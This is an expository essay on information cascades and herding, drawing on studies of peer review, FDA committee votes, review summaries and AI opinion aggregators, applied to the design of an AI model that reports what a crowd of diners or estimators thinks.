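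In peer review at academic conferences, reviewers generally score a paper alone, then read one another's reviews and the authors' reply, and then discuss the paper. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, tested whether the person who opens the discussion sways the result. They chose 1,544 papers submitted to ICML 2020, a large machine learning conference, that seemed close to the borderline and whose reviewers disagreed.

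For a random half of the papers, the experimenters asked the most favourable reviewer to start the discussion and then asked the least favourable to contribute. For the other half, they reversed the order. Asking both reviewers in each case kept the mix of participants similar. The requests affected who spoke first. On a scale from 1 to 6, the reviewers who opened the discussion had given an average initial score of 4.03 when the most favourable reviewer was asked to start, and 2.76 when the least favourable was.

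The opening speaker's opinion made no detectable difference to the outcome. Herding should have raised the acceptance rate in the group where the opening speaker favoured the paper, but the rate was slightly lower there, at 21% compared with 25%. That difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval rules out an increase of more than about one percentage point. Average scores hardly changed in either group.

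Every reviewer in the trial scored first, so the trial does not show that scoring first prevented herding. Stelmakh and colleagues suggest that reviewers may have been anchored to their own opinions, but also that reviewing is analytical work, which may make people less prone to herding. An assistant's designers would need to compare users who answer first with users who don't.

The reviewers did influence one another in a different way. Their scores moved towards the average of the initial scores, and the spread of scores for each paper fell by about a fifth, so final scores were less independent than initial ones. Greater agreement isn't necessarily an improvement. In an earlier study of medical reviewers, which Stelmakh and colleagues describe, discussion made the two reviewers in a pair agree more with each other, but not with reviewers in other pairs who had judged the same cases.

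Asking users for their own opinion before showing them the crowd's can fail if they don't have any evidence yet. A visitor who knows nothing about two restaurants can only guess, so the assistant should show the menus and photographs before asking. Users may also answer at random just to see the report, but random answers do less damage than copying. If half of the users toss a coin and the rest are right 70% of the time, the average first answer is right 60% of the time, and a majority of 101 answers is still right about 98% of the time. If half instead copy a crowd that is wrong, only 35% of the answers are right, and collecting more of them makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

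Some group-decision tools let organisers hide results. Polis is a consultation tool in which people vote on statements written by other participants. The Computational Democracy Project's *Configuration Scenarios* advises organisers to turn off Polis's live picture of opinion if they worry that it will affect votes. It also gives reasons to leave it on, such as transparency and the enjoyment some participants get from watching their position change. Loomio's *Blind voting and anonymous polls* describes a stricter setting that hides the results from everyone until the poll closes. This works for a decision with a deadline, but not for a choice that people make repeatedly, such as where to eat each night.

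In the news experiment by Lu and colleagues, asking people for their own view before showing them the crowd's did not clearly improve their accuracy, so it may mainly benefit later users.

### Voting at the same time

The advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) provide a longer test of hiding people's verdicts from one another. These panels of outside experts discuss whether new drugs and medical devices are safe and effective. Members used to vote aloud in turn, explaining their reasons. In 2007 the agency began moving to simultaneous voting.

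The FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) recommends a new order in which members discuss the question thoroughly, vote at the same time without further discussion, and then hear each member's name and vote read aloud, after which they can explain their votes. The guidance cites Banerjee's model of herding as one reason for the change.

In *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, Chan and Markou compared 563 committee meetings from 1999 to 2016. The share of questions that ended in a unanimous vote fell from about 45% to 26% after the change, which is consistent with members having copied earlier votes before it.

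However, the discussions had also changed. Members raised a wider range of subjects, shared speaking time more equally and asked one another more questions. Once the researchers accounted for the range of subjects, the effect of the voting procedure on unanimity was less than half as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero. They argue that members had more incentive to use the discussion to find out what their colleagues knew, because they could no longer hear others' votes and reasons before casting their own votes.

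*Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2019) estimates that copying did play a part. In its model of voting on new drugs, about half of the panellists were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes went the other way. About 9% of the votes cast in turn were actually copied. That is about one vote in a committee of 12, which can be enough to make a divided committee unanimous. Both explanations can be true, and neither study could observe what members privately believed.

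Recommendations made under the new procedure also seem to have been better. Among drugs that a committee recommended and the FDA approved, 6 of 70 were later withdrawn or discontinued for safety or effectiveness under the old procedure, compared with 5 of 145 under the new one. These numbers are too small to establish a difference. The evidence is clearer for boxed warnings, which alert doctors and patients to serious risks. Among drugs that the FDA first approved without a boxed warning, 14 of the 43 reviewed under the old procedure later received one, compared with 6 of the 68 reviewed under the new procedure. This fall was still statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for newer drugs having been on sale for less time.

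Committees recommended 67% of drugs before the change and 72% after it, so the improvement did not come from rejecting more drugs. But every committee changed its procedure at about the same time, so none kept the old one for comparison, and other changes in drug regulation could explain some of the improvement.

Hiding votes also does not remove the effects of what people say. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined divided votes by one FDA device panel between 1997 and 2005. Members assigned to speak later were more likely to be in the minority, even at meetings where everyone voted at the same time. The reason is unclear, since simple copying would have put later speakers in the majority.

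Hiding what people say would be a poor remedy for cascades. *Innovation Adoption by Committee* (Canen and Iaryczower, 2024) finds that deliberation makes FDA panels significantly more accurate. Chan and Markou's advice is to "share information, but suppress sharing of judgments". An assistant could follow this advice by telling a diner, before they choose, that one restaurant has steep stairs and the other is loud after eight. It would say how many people prefer each one only after the diner had chosen.

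A committee member has a reason to prepare because their vote is final. A user who gives an assistant a first answer, and can change it after seeing the crowd's view, has much less reason to think hard. The assistant may get more thoughtful first answers if it tells users that other people will later rely on those answers.

### Withholding information so that people try new options

A crowd can also get stuck because nobody has tried the alternative. Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014), in *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"*, study this in a model where people have no private signals. They arrive one at a time, and each chooses between two options of unknown quality. A planner, such as a review site, learns how good an option is as soon as one person has tried it, and decides what to tell the next person.

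In their example, option A's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 5, with an average of 2, and option B's is equally likely to be anywhere from −5 to 5, with an average of 0. The first person chooses A. If the planner then reveals A's quality, the second person tries B only if A's quality is below 0, which happens one time in six. Otherwise everyone chooses A forever. Overall, there is about a 21% chance that everyone keeps choosing A although B is better.

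The planner can do better by revealing less. Suppose it keeps A's quality secret and recommends B to the second person whenever A's quality is 1 or lower. The second person can then infer that A's quality is between −1 and 1, with an average of 0. That is no better than they expect from B, so they have no reason to refuse. The second person now tries B one time in three, and the chance that people never discover that B is better falls to about 13%, even if nobody else explores.

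People who come later can accept riskier recommendations. When the third person hears "choose B", the second person may have already tried B and found it better. This possible benefit makes up for the chance that the third person is the one exploring. Kremer and colleagues prove that only a limited number of people need to explore, however many come after them. Everyone else gets the better option, so the average loss per person shrinks towards zero as the crowd grows.

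Complete secrecy would also fail. People who heard nothing would all choose A because it is better on average, so nobody would try B. The planner does better by giving recommendations that are worth following while hiding some of the evidence behind them.

The navigation app Waze faces this problem because it can measure traffic speed on a road only when drivers are using it there. Kremer and colleagues cite the company's president as admitting that the app sometimes recommends a route because it lacks information about that route. They note that the company has to be careful how often it does this, since drivers who lose time may stop using the app.

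Users who don't know their place in the queue are easier to persuade to explore. If everyone thinks they are equally likely to be anywhere in it, the planner can achieve the best possible result for the group, because each person is much more likely to benefit from exploration than to have to explore. Most users of an assistant are in this position. The scheme still requires them to trust an adviser that openly withholds information, and to understand why its advice is worth taking.

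Dasgupta, Fiala and Mol (2024), in *For the 'Greater Good'*, tested whether people follow similar recommendations. They recruited 2,600 people online and put them in groups of four. Each group had two places in option A and two in option B. Option A was worth 300 points to everyone. Option B was worth 100, 300 or 500, depending on the person, with an average of 300.

Some participants learned what B was worth to them. Others learned only the probabilities, and a third set also received a recommendation that a computer had chosen to maximise their group's total points. In theory, everyone should have followed the recommendation, and their groups should have earned more than groups with full information. The recommendation would have sent the people with the most to gain from B there, whereas fully informed people compete for places without considering the others.

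People followed the recommendation only 74% of the time. Groups given recommendations earned 93.2% of the maximum, compared with 93.9% for groups given full information and 89.7% for groups given only the probabilities. In another version of the game, B was less attractive on average, and some people would have had to sacrifice points for the group. In that version, groups given recommendations earned 89.0% of the maximum and those given full information earned 92.5%. Many participants found the game hard to understand, and more than 60% missed at least one comprehension question.

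This was only an indirect test of withholding information from a crowd. Participants chose at the same time without seeing anyone else's choice, and their problem was how to share limited places. Nobody had to explore an untried option for the benefit of later people. Still, the result shows that a scheme can lose its theoretical advantage when users don't follow the reasoning behind it. This is less likely to happen with holdout groups, because their members only need to choose for themselves.

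### When hiding does more harm than good

People who decide without seeing the crowd's view may miss useful information, since even a live count that can start a cascade improves most people's choices. They may not be much consoled to hear that their uninformed choice will help strangers.

The benefit to strangers is also small when few people will use the report. If only 50 people will ever choose, the best plan is to have about 12 of them decide alone. An average of 44 people then end up at the better restaurant, compared with about 42 with a live count. That gain may not justify the extra trouble, especially if users who can't see the count look up a rating on another site.

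An assistant should share some information immediately, without waiting for a holdout group or a minimum number of answers. If three diners report food poisoning, for example, the assistant should warn the next one. The warning may influence later choices, but a designer can record who saw it and exclude those people from the independent count.

Seeing other people's estimates can improve the group's answer. *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) found that group estimates became more accurate when people exchanged them in networks where everyone had similar influence. In networks with a dominant central person, the estimates were more likely to get worse.

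Seeing the average of everyone's estimates can make a group more accurate. Suppose 5,000 people will attend a festival and three people estimate the number. One knows the advance bookings and says 5,000, while the others say 8,000 and 11,000. All three then see the average, which is 8,000. The informed person stays at 5,000. The other two each go halfway from their own estimate to the average, which leaves one at 8,000 and brings the other down to 9,500. The new average is 7,500, which is closer to the truth.

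The exchange would have done harm if only the informed person had moved, because their estimate would have risen to 6,500 and the average to 8,500. If all three had moved halfway, the average would not have changed. Showing people the crowd's estimate therefore helps when those who know more stick to their own estimates. They may not, since people with strong private signals followed the crowd too readily in March and Ziegelmeyer's experiment.

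The festival organiser can find out which of these happens by collecting estimates before and after people see the average, then comparing both sets with the actual attendance. If the second set is consistently closer, hiding the average from everyone would make the estimates less accurate. The first set is still worth keeping, because only it shows how much people disagreed before they saw the average.

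## Deciding what the report says

A festival organiser who shows people only the average estimate is deciding what to report, and leaves out how far apart the estimates were. A restaurant assistant makes the same kind of decision when it summarises a hundred opinions in a sentence or two. Different summaries of the same opinions can all be true and still lead readers to different choices.

### Four truthful reports of the same opinions

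Suppose 100 diners have eaten at both restaurants and give their opinions without seeing anyone else's. Sixty-two prefer A, 14 of them strongly and 48 slightly. Thirty-eight prefer B, 28 of them strongly and 10 slightly. Most of A's supporters like the food, and 30 of B's supporters say A is too loud for conversation.

| Content | How it reads | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Bare majority | "Most diners prefer A." | A is ahead, by an unknown margin among an unknown number of people |
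| Count | "62 of 100 diners prefer A and 38 prefer B." | The margin and the number of people |
| Full distribution | "14 strongly prefer A, 48 slightly prefer A, 10 slightly prefer B and 28 strongly prefer B." | A's supporters mostly have a mild preference and B's a strong one |
| Reasons with the minority view | "62 of 100 diners prefer A, mostly for the food. 38 prefer B, and 30 of them say A is too loud for conversation." | Which restaurant suits the reader |

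The first report would also be true if there were only three diners and two preferred A. In the basic model with q = 0.7, a split of 2 to 1 gives odds of 7 to 3 in favour of A, while a split of 62 to 38 gives odds of more than 600 million to 1.

The second figure makes no sense as a guide to choosing a restaurant, because the model assumes that everyone wants the same thing, and these diners disagree mostly about noise. A count can lead readers to mistake a difference in taste for evidence about quality. Someone who wants to talk can learn only from the fourth report that they should probably go to B.

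The fourth report also distorts the record of diners' choices less. If 40 of the next 100 diners want a quiet meal, a report that gives only the majority's choice could lead all 100 to choose A, while one that gives the reasons would lead about 40 to choose B. Those 40 choices show what the diners wanted, but they are not independent evidence that A is loud, because the diners learned that from the report.

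The report should give the number of people on each side along with their reasons. If 95 diners preferred A and five preferred B, giving each side one sentence would make the split look even. The report should also give the number of people who had seen an earlier report, so that readers can allow for the chance that some of them copied it.

No published experiment appears to have compared all four kinds of report, but some experiments are relevant to choosing between them. In the experiment with panels of AI advisers, for instance, people kept a correct answer far more often when one adviser dissented than when the panel was unanimous.

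### Totals that count only one side

An assistant often has data on how many people chose an option, but not on how many considered it and decided against it. For example, "Forty people booked this week" omits the people who considered the restaurant and didn't book.

Guarino, Harmgart and Huck (2011), in *Aggregate information cascades*, modelled people who choose in a random order, don't know their place in it, and see only how many earlier people adopted an option. In theory, a cascade can form on adopting but never on not adopting. If everyone who saw zero adoptions refused, whatever their own signal, nobody would ever adopt, and everyone would see zero whether the option was good or bad. The zero would then carry no information, so a person with a good signal would do better to adopt.

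In *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*, Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck tested this with 195 participants, mostly students, in groups of 3, 10 or 19. Signals were right 70% of the time. Participants said what they would do for each combination of signal and total number of adopters, and a computer then put them in a random order and worked out the results. In theory, a person with a bad signal should adopt after seeing two adopters in a group of 3, four in a group of 10 or seven in a group of 19. Four out of ten can be enough because the person doesn't know how many of the ten have chosen yet.

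| | Group of 3 | Group of 10 | Group of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted with a good signal after seeing no adopters (theory: 100%) | 71% | 46% | 41% |
| Adopted with a bad signal after seeing enough adopters (theory: 100%) | 86% | 66% | 55% |
| Correct choices in theory | 72% | 74% | 75% |
| Correct choices in the experiment | 66% | 61% | 63% |

In the larger groups, cascades of non-adoption were common. When participants saw no adopters, just over half chose not to adopt, regardless of their own signal. They also copied less than they should have when many people had adopted. A participant who ignored the totals and followed their own signal would have been right 70% of the time, so the one-sided total made people's choices worse in every group.

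Refusing an option after seeing no adopters is an understandable mistake in a large group. If everyone follows the theory, a person with a good signal who sees no adopters faces odds of (1 − 0.3ⁿ)/(1 − 0.7ⁿ) that the option is good, where n is the size of the group. Those odds are 1.48 to 1 in a group of 3 but only 1.001 to 1 in a group of 19, where the lack of adopters almost exactly cancels the good signal. The real odds in the groups of 19 were 1.41 to 1, because many earlier people had also refused in spite of good signals, so the lack of adopters was weaker evidence against the option than participants took it to be.

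A new restaurant with few bookings could suffer in the same way. The participants knew the size of their group, which users of an assistant usually don't. A designer can help by having the assistant report a denominator, as in "40 of the 55 people who compared these restaurants booked this one". This is still imperfect, since some of the other 15 may have stayed at home rather than booked elsewhere.

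Cavatorta and colleagues apply the result to a health agency worried about doctors rushing to adopt a new treatment. The theory suggests the agency should not publish the number of adopters, because a cascade can form only on the choice people can see. The experiment gives the agency reason to doubt that advice, since publishing a low number might discourage adoption.

### Passing on only a recommendation

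Leaving out detail can sometimes deter a cascade. A theoretical result from 2006 shows this for organisations in which each level passes up an overall recommendation without the details behind it. People at the next level are less certain how far to trust the recommendation, so they rely more on their own views and pass those on.

Whether this works depends on how much the reader knows. Suppose three people vote, each with an independent signal that is right 70% of the time. The majority is right 78.4% of the time, and a unanimous vote is right 92.7% of the time. A reader whose own signal is right 85% of the time will follow that signal if they hear only the recommendation, but will copy the recommendation if they learn that the vote was unanimous. Hiding how the vote split keeps this reader's evidence in the record, but makes the reader somewhat less accurate.

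Hiding the details has the opposite effect on a reader whose own signal is right 75% of the time. The bare recommendation is more reliable than their signal, so they copy it every time. A two-to-one vote is no more informative than a single signal, so if they knew the votes, they would copy only a unanimous one, which happens 37% of the time.

Passing on only a recommendation therefore suits a senior manager who knows more than the staff making it and realises that it may rest on little evidence. It is less suitable for a visitor choosing a restaurant, who usually knows less than the crowd and may assume that the crowd is large.

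### An average or every estimate

When reporting numerical estimates, an assistant can give the average or list every estimate. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, had 144 students in Zurich answer factual questions five times each. Between rounds, some students saw nothing about other people's answers, some saw the average and some saw every estimate. Seeing others' answers narrowed the range of estimates without making the group more accurate, and people became more confident.

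Farrell (2011) replied in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd* that the individual estimates had improved. Both findings can be true, because the average squared error of individual estimates equals the squared error of their average plus their variance (how spread out they are). If the estimates move closer together while their average stays the same, the average individual error falls even though the crowd's estimate is no more accurate.

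When all three people in the earlier festival example move halfway to their average of 8,000, their estimates change from 5,000, 8,000 and 11,000 to 6,500, 8,000 and 9,500. The average of their squared errors falls by 30%, but the range no longer includes the true attendance of 5,000. An organiser who sees only the second set of estimates might rule out the correct answer.

A list of estimates shows disagreement, which an average does not. Three people who all say 8,000 produce the same average as the three above. A list also exposes mistakes. If 99 people estimate 5,000 and one types 500,000 by accident, the average is 9,950. If a list would be too long to read, the assistant can give the median and the range that contains most estimates.

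Readers can't tell from either format whose estimate to trust. If the report mentions the advance bookings behind the estimate of 5,000, the others have a reason to move towards that estimate instead of towards the middle.

### Whether the summary matches the opinions

Reasons and minority views help only if the assistant reports them correctly, and it can miss them before it starts writing. Many assistants first search a collection of documents and pass a small selection to the language model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. If five of 100 opinions express a particular view, even a random selection of 20 has about a one-in-three chance of missing it.

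Real searches do not retrieve texts at random. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions* (2026) compared an ordinary collection of texts with one enriched to help represent opinions. When the system retrieved 20 items, the mix of sentiment from the ordinary collection was 18% to 48% further from the true mix than that from the enriched collection. Human evaluators preferred the answers based on the enriched collection 79.2% of the time.

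Selecting passages that differ in meaning, a common way to add variety, may still leave out opposing views. "The room was quiet" and "the room was not quiet" are similar by the usual measures, so a system that avoids near-duplicates might drop one of them.

The model can then change the tone of what it receives. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) found that language models' summaries of product reviews and news interviews changed the sentiment of the original in 26.42% of cases. It also reports that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a model's summary than after reading the original review.

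The buying experiment used only summaries that had wrongly turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one, as Alessa and colleagues explain in a reply to reviewers, so its result applies to that kind of error. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, the 70 participants chose to buy in 84% of cases after reading these summaries and in 52% after reading the original reviews.

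Such errors were uncommon. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, found that the four models tested turned neutral or negative Amazon reviews positive in about 4% of all cases. The most common change was from positive to neutral. If the 32-point effect applied to 4% of summaries, overall purchases would rise by a little over one percentage point, before counting any sales lost to summaries that were too negative.

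Even the rate of changed sentiment is uncertain. The researchers used another language model to label texts as positive, neutral or negative, and its labels matched the reviewers' star ratings 92% of the time. If it mislabelled 8% of originals and 8% of summaries independently, about 15% of pairs would appear to have changed even if none had. The models that wrote the summaries were also small or old, and each summary condensed a single text, which is easier than combining a crowd's opinions.

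Tests with many opinions are more relevant. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* used film reviews, and in about 40% of cases critics openly contradicted one another about an aspect of the film, such as plot or pacing. Some strong models, including GPT-5, represented the disagreement reasonably well when they combined the reviews themselves, but others did much worse.

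The researchers got steadier results by separating the two jobs. One step extracted each critic's view of each aspect, a formula combined those views, and a language model then only put the result into words. A restaurant assistant could likewise count how many diners complained about noise before a model writes anything. The designer can then check the numbers in the text against the count, although mistakes in extracting the diners' views would affect both.

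Designers should be careful about using another language model to check the finished text. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, 4,500 people each wrote an opinion on a public question and then rated a summary of other people's opinions. The correlation between ordinary language models' ratings and people's never exceeded 0.4. A small model that the researchers had trained on such ratings reached about 0.48 overall, still far too low to replace asking people. The study also found that the order in which a model received the opinions affected its summary, so designers should shuffle them and compare the results.

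Quan and Shen found that TripAdvisor's AI summaries made hotels look more alike than their reviews did, a problem that checking one summary at a time can miss. The summaries raised the measured sentiment by up to about 0.4 for poor hotels and 0.2 for good ones. If every hotel sounds pleasant, readers learn little from the summaries and may rely on something else, such as a hotel's popularity.

### Statements written for a group to endorse

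An assistant can also ask the people it describes whether they accept the description. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested a system called the Habermas Machine. Members of a small group each write an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses those predictions to select a statement, the members criticise it, and the system revises it.

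Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. Successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority's position. This is better than leaving the minority out, but either deliberation or copying could have made the groups less divided.

Suppose three residents want to close a street for the festival, and two object because shops need their morning deliveries. The revised statement supports closing the street after eleven. The two objectors have responded to a reason if they accept it because the deliveries can still arrive, but they may have copied the majority if they accept it because it begins "most of the group supports closing the street".

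A designer could test whether the reasons or the level of support is changing people's minds by showing some groups only the reasons and others only the level of support. If agreement rises as much in the groups that see only the level of support, the reasons are probably not changing people's minds. Asking former objectors what would make them object again would also help, since someone persuaded by the delivery arrangement should object again if it falls through.

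Endorsement is weak evidence that a statement is true, because the system selects statements it expects people to endorse. If five people agree on the final wording, their agreement also shouldn't count as five independent opinions. The Habermas Machine at least collects each person's opinion before showing them the group's, so the five original opinions remain available.

### Two-sided summaries and AI labels

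Readers may respond to a summary's label as well as its content. In *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Choi, Ghose and colleagues report a nine-month field experiment with 152,634 users of a car-shopping site in Asia whose cars cost about $62,000 on average. The site randomly showed each user either no review summary or one of six kinds. The summaries gave either strengths and weaknesses or strengths alone, and were labeled as written by AI, labeled as written by a human editor, or unlabeled.

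| Summary | Label | Requests for a dealer appointment, per car viewed | Purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2.49% | 60 |
| Strengths and weaknesses | None | 2.51% | 70 |
| Strengths and weaknesses | Human editor | 2.41% | 97 |
| Strengths and weaknesses | AI | 2.97% | 38 |
| Strengths only | None | 2.70% | 85 |
| Strengths only | Human editor | 2.70% | 110 |
| Strengths only | AI | 2.47% | 87 |

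In groups of about the same size, adding an AI label to a two-sided summary led to more appointments but roughly halved purchases. Both differences were statistically significant. Choi and colleagues suggest that shoppers assume an AI has processed a large number of reviews, which would make the strengths seem worth investigating but also make the weaknesses seem widespread when it is time to buy. Both effects were larger for cars with more reviews, which supports this explanation.

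If that explanation is right, an AI label makes readers think the summary is based on more opinions, which is the mistake that starts cascades too early. Stating the number of reviews might correct that mistake, but the experiment did not test this.

Fewer purchases are not necessarily a bad result. The experiment did not measure whether buyers were happy with their cars, so the AI label may have led people to pass up good cars or avoid bad ones. The purchase counts are also too small for their exact ratios to be reliable.

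Purchases were more than twice as high when a summary with an AI label left out the weaknesses, but leaving them out made no clear difference when the summary had no label. An operator that has to label its summaries, as China has required of many online services since September 2025, could therefore profit from making them one-sided. A rule that requires labels but doesn't regulate content might reduce how much dissent readers see.

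### Operators with a stake in the outcome

An operator can steer a crowd without lying or removing anyone's opinion. *Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) models a planner, such as a restaurant recommendation system, that decides how precise each person's private signal will be. Everyone also sees earlier choices and knows how precise the earlier signals were. An altruistic planner tries to get people to choose correctly, while a biased one tries to get them to choose a particular option, perhaps because that restaurant pays it a commission.

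The biased planner sometimes gains by being vague. Suppose that, based on the public history, there is a 65% chance that A is better, and that private signals are normally right 70% of the time. A diner whose signal favours B then puts the chance for A at 44% and goes to B. If the planner makes the signals vaguer, so that they are right only 64% of the time, the same diner puts the chance for A at 51% and goes to A. Everyone else also goes to A, whatever their signal, and a cascade begins.

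The share of diners who choose A rises from an expected 56% to 100%, although A is no more likely than before to be the better choice. Each diner is now right 65% of the time, compared with 70% if the signals had stayed as they were. Later diners lose more, because choices no longer add information to the public history.

The same planner may make signals more precise when its favoured option is behind. If the chance that A is better has fallen to 25%, signals that are right 70% of the time can't persuade anyone to go there. If the signals are right slightly more than 75% of the time, a diner whose signal favours A will choose it. The extra precision will probably produce more signals against A, but the diners who receive them would not have chosen A anyway.

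By contrast, an altruistic planner makes signals very precise when opinion is evenly balanced, if that doesn't take too much effort. When opinion is somewhat stronger, the planner makes signals just precise enough to keep people's choices informative. If opinion is 80% for A, for example, signals have to be right 80% of the time, because with anything weaker everyone copies. When opinion is very strong, the planner stops putting effort into precision.

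Arghal and colleagues also ran simulations in which language models played the planner, wrote the messages and acted as customers deciding whether to buy a car. The planners usually chose a precision within 10% of the best one. When the car was bad and the planner wanted to sell it, customers' welfare fell by 40% to 50%. No human customers took part, so the loss is only a rough guide to what a real assistant could do.

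The planner in the model also cannot lie or select only favourable facts, and people know how precise their signals are. These limits may not apply to a real operator. Users of a restaurant assistant would not know that "some diners mentioned the atmosphere" had replaced "30 of 100 diners said it was too loud for conversation". They might give the vague version too much weight, or not notice that anything was missing.

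A biased operator has reason to give precise details about its favoured option when that option is behind, and vague ones when it is narrowly ahead. An auditor can look for this pattern by comparing past reports on restaurants that pay commission with reports on similar ones that don't, and checking whether the level of detail changes with a restaurant's popularity. The operator can make such steering harder by fixing the report's format in advance, with the same counts and the same space for complaints whichever restaurant is ahead.

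## Deciding how often to refresh the report and how many reporters to use

A report's contents can change even if its format is fixed in advance. People read the report, adjust their opinions, and share them with one another and with the assistant, which uses them in the next report. A designer has to decide how quickly new reports should replace old ones, and whether a single reporter should cover every subject.

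### People and an aggregator that learn from each other

An *aggregator* is a system that combines a population's opinions into one output and shows it back to that population. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, add an AI aggregator to the DeGroot model, a standard account of how opinions spread through a network. Each person starts with one private estimate of some quantity, such as attendance at a festival. In every later round, they take a weighted average of their neighbours' estimates (which can include their own) and the AI's latest output:

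pᵢ(t+1) = (1 − βᵢ) × Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ pⱼ(t) + βᵢ a(t)

Here pᵢ(t) is person i's estimate in round t, Tᵢⱼ is the weight they give to person j, a(t) is the AI's output and βᵢ is the weight they give to the AI. The AI updates its output in a similar way:

a(t+1) = ρ a(t) + (1 − ρ) × Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ(t)

The weights wᵢ add up to one and set how much each person's estimate counts towards the output. The number ρ is the share of the old output kept at each refresh, and is unrelated to the correlation ρ in the hotel audit. A lower ρ means faster refreshing. Each refresh replaces 80% of the old output when ρ is 0.2, and 10% when ρ is 0.9.

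Everyone eventually settles on the same estimate. Because all the starting estimates are equally reliable, the best possible result is their simple average. The *learning gap* is the distance between that average and the estimate the group settles on. The AI helps if it makes the gap smaller.

This is gradual averaging. People move a little in each round, without allowing for the possibility that they are hearing the same opinion several times. It isn't an information cascade in the strict sense, because nobody reasons that earlier choices outweigh their own evidence.

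### A two-group example

Suppose 60% of the people estimating attendance are residents and 40% are traders. Residents start with an average estimate of 5,000 and traders with 10,000, so the overall average is 7,000. Residents give a weight of 0.9 to other residents and 0.1 to traders, while traders give 0.7 to other traders and 0.3 to residents. Without an AI, residents end up with 75% of the influence despite being 60% of the people. Everyone settles on 6,250, which is 750 below the overall average, so the learning gap is 750.

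If we now add an AI that weights the groups by size, and everyone gives it a weight of 0.3, its first output is 7,000, which is exactly right because nobody has influenced anybody yet. As people talk, the residents' average rises to 5,500 and the traders' falls to 8,500. Traders move further because they listen to residents more than residents listen to them, so the average over everyone drops to 6,700. At the next refresh, an AI with ρ at 0.2 lowers its output to 6,760, while one with ρ at 0.9 lowers it only to 6,970. The AI with the lower ρ updates faster, so its output reflects more of the imbalance in who listens to whom, and that output then influences everyone.

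The table shows where the group ends up with three different sets of weights.

| Weight the AI gives residents | Residents' influence, fast (ρ = 0.2) | Residents' influence, slow (ρ = 0.9) | Final estimate, fast | Final estimate, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, their share of the people | 68% | 63% | 6,620 | 6,870 |
| 90% | 82% | 87% | 5,880 | 5,630 |
| 30% | 53% | 38% | 7,370 | 8,110 |

Slow refreshing helps only when the weights are right. As ρ approaches 1, the residents' influence approaches the weight the AI gives them. That is good if the weight is 60%. If it is 90%, both fast and slow refreshing make the estimate worse than having no AI, and slow refreshing does more harm. A weight of 30% overcorrects. Compared with having no AI, the estimate is still better with fast refreshing but worse with slow refreshing. A weight of 75%, the influence residents already have, would change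 nothing at any speed.

An operator may set these weights without meaning to. If residents write nine posts in ten and the assistant counts every post equally, residents get 90% of the weight. The operator therefore has to check who writes the reviews before deciding to refresh slowly.

### When the designer doesn't know who listens to whom

A designer who knew every number in the example could find good weights for either speed. Giving residents 45% of the weight with fast refreshing, or 57% with slow refreshing, would bring the group to 7,000. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that some range of weights helps at any speed, as long as the designer knows how the groups are connected and how much each relies on the AI.

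Designers rarely know these things, so the main theorem is about weights that reduce the learning gap in many situations, ranging from moderately to extremely segregated groups and covering every combination of reliance on the AI. For a 60–40 split, these situations have to include groups whose members are more than 30 times as likely to be linked to one another as to outsiders. Some range of weights helps in every situation if ρ is above a threshold, but none does if ρ is below it, where refreshing is faster. The proof shows that the threshold is at least one half, so no range of weights helps in every situation if each refresh replaces at least half of the old output.

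The festival example shows how fast refreshing can fail. If the weights stay at 60% and 40% but only traders consult the AI, its output brings them more of the residents' opinions, while nothing brings residents more of the traders' opinions. With fast refreshing, residents' influence rises to 76%, slightly worse than with no AI. With slow refreshing, it falls to 71%. If only residents consult the AI, their influence falls to 65% or 62%, depending on the refresh speed. Slow refreshing therefore helps no matter which group uses the AI, while fast refreshing helps only when residents use it.

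An AI fails this strict test if it does harm in a single situation, even one where one group relies on the AI almost completely and the other ignores it. A fast AI could therefore fail the test and still help most of the towns that used it.

A designer also can't convert the threshold into a number of days, because a round in the model is one exchange of opinions between people. The AI's refresh rate has to be compared with how fast people talk. A weekly refresh might be slow for a festival that the whole town is discussing, but fast for a hotel whose guests never meet.

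### Separate reporters for separate subjects

Acemoglu and colleagues also compare one global aggregator with several local ones, each of which covers a single subject and draws only on people who know it first-hand. This example keeps the same two groups and their listening habits, but the smaller group is now called visitors. Residents have eaten in the town's restaurants, and visitors have stayed in its hotels. People start with an estimate of zero on the subject they know nothing about, and that zero is averaged in with everyone else's estimates. The table shows how much of the informed group's knowledge remains in the final opinion.

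| With ρ at 0.2 | Restaurants | Hotels |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 75% | 25% |
| One global AI that weights the groups by size | 68% | 32% |
| Two local AIs | 88% | 62% |

The figures for the local AIs assume that people give a weight of 0.4 to the AI for the subject they know and 0.2 to the other one. At any refresh speed, local AIs improve learning on both subjects compared with having no AI, as long as each draws only on the group informed about its subject and that group relies on it more than the other group does. Replacing them with a single global AI always makes learning worse on at least one subject. The global AI applies the same weights to both subjects, so its two percentages always add up to 100, and a gain on hotels means an equal loss on restaurants.

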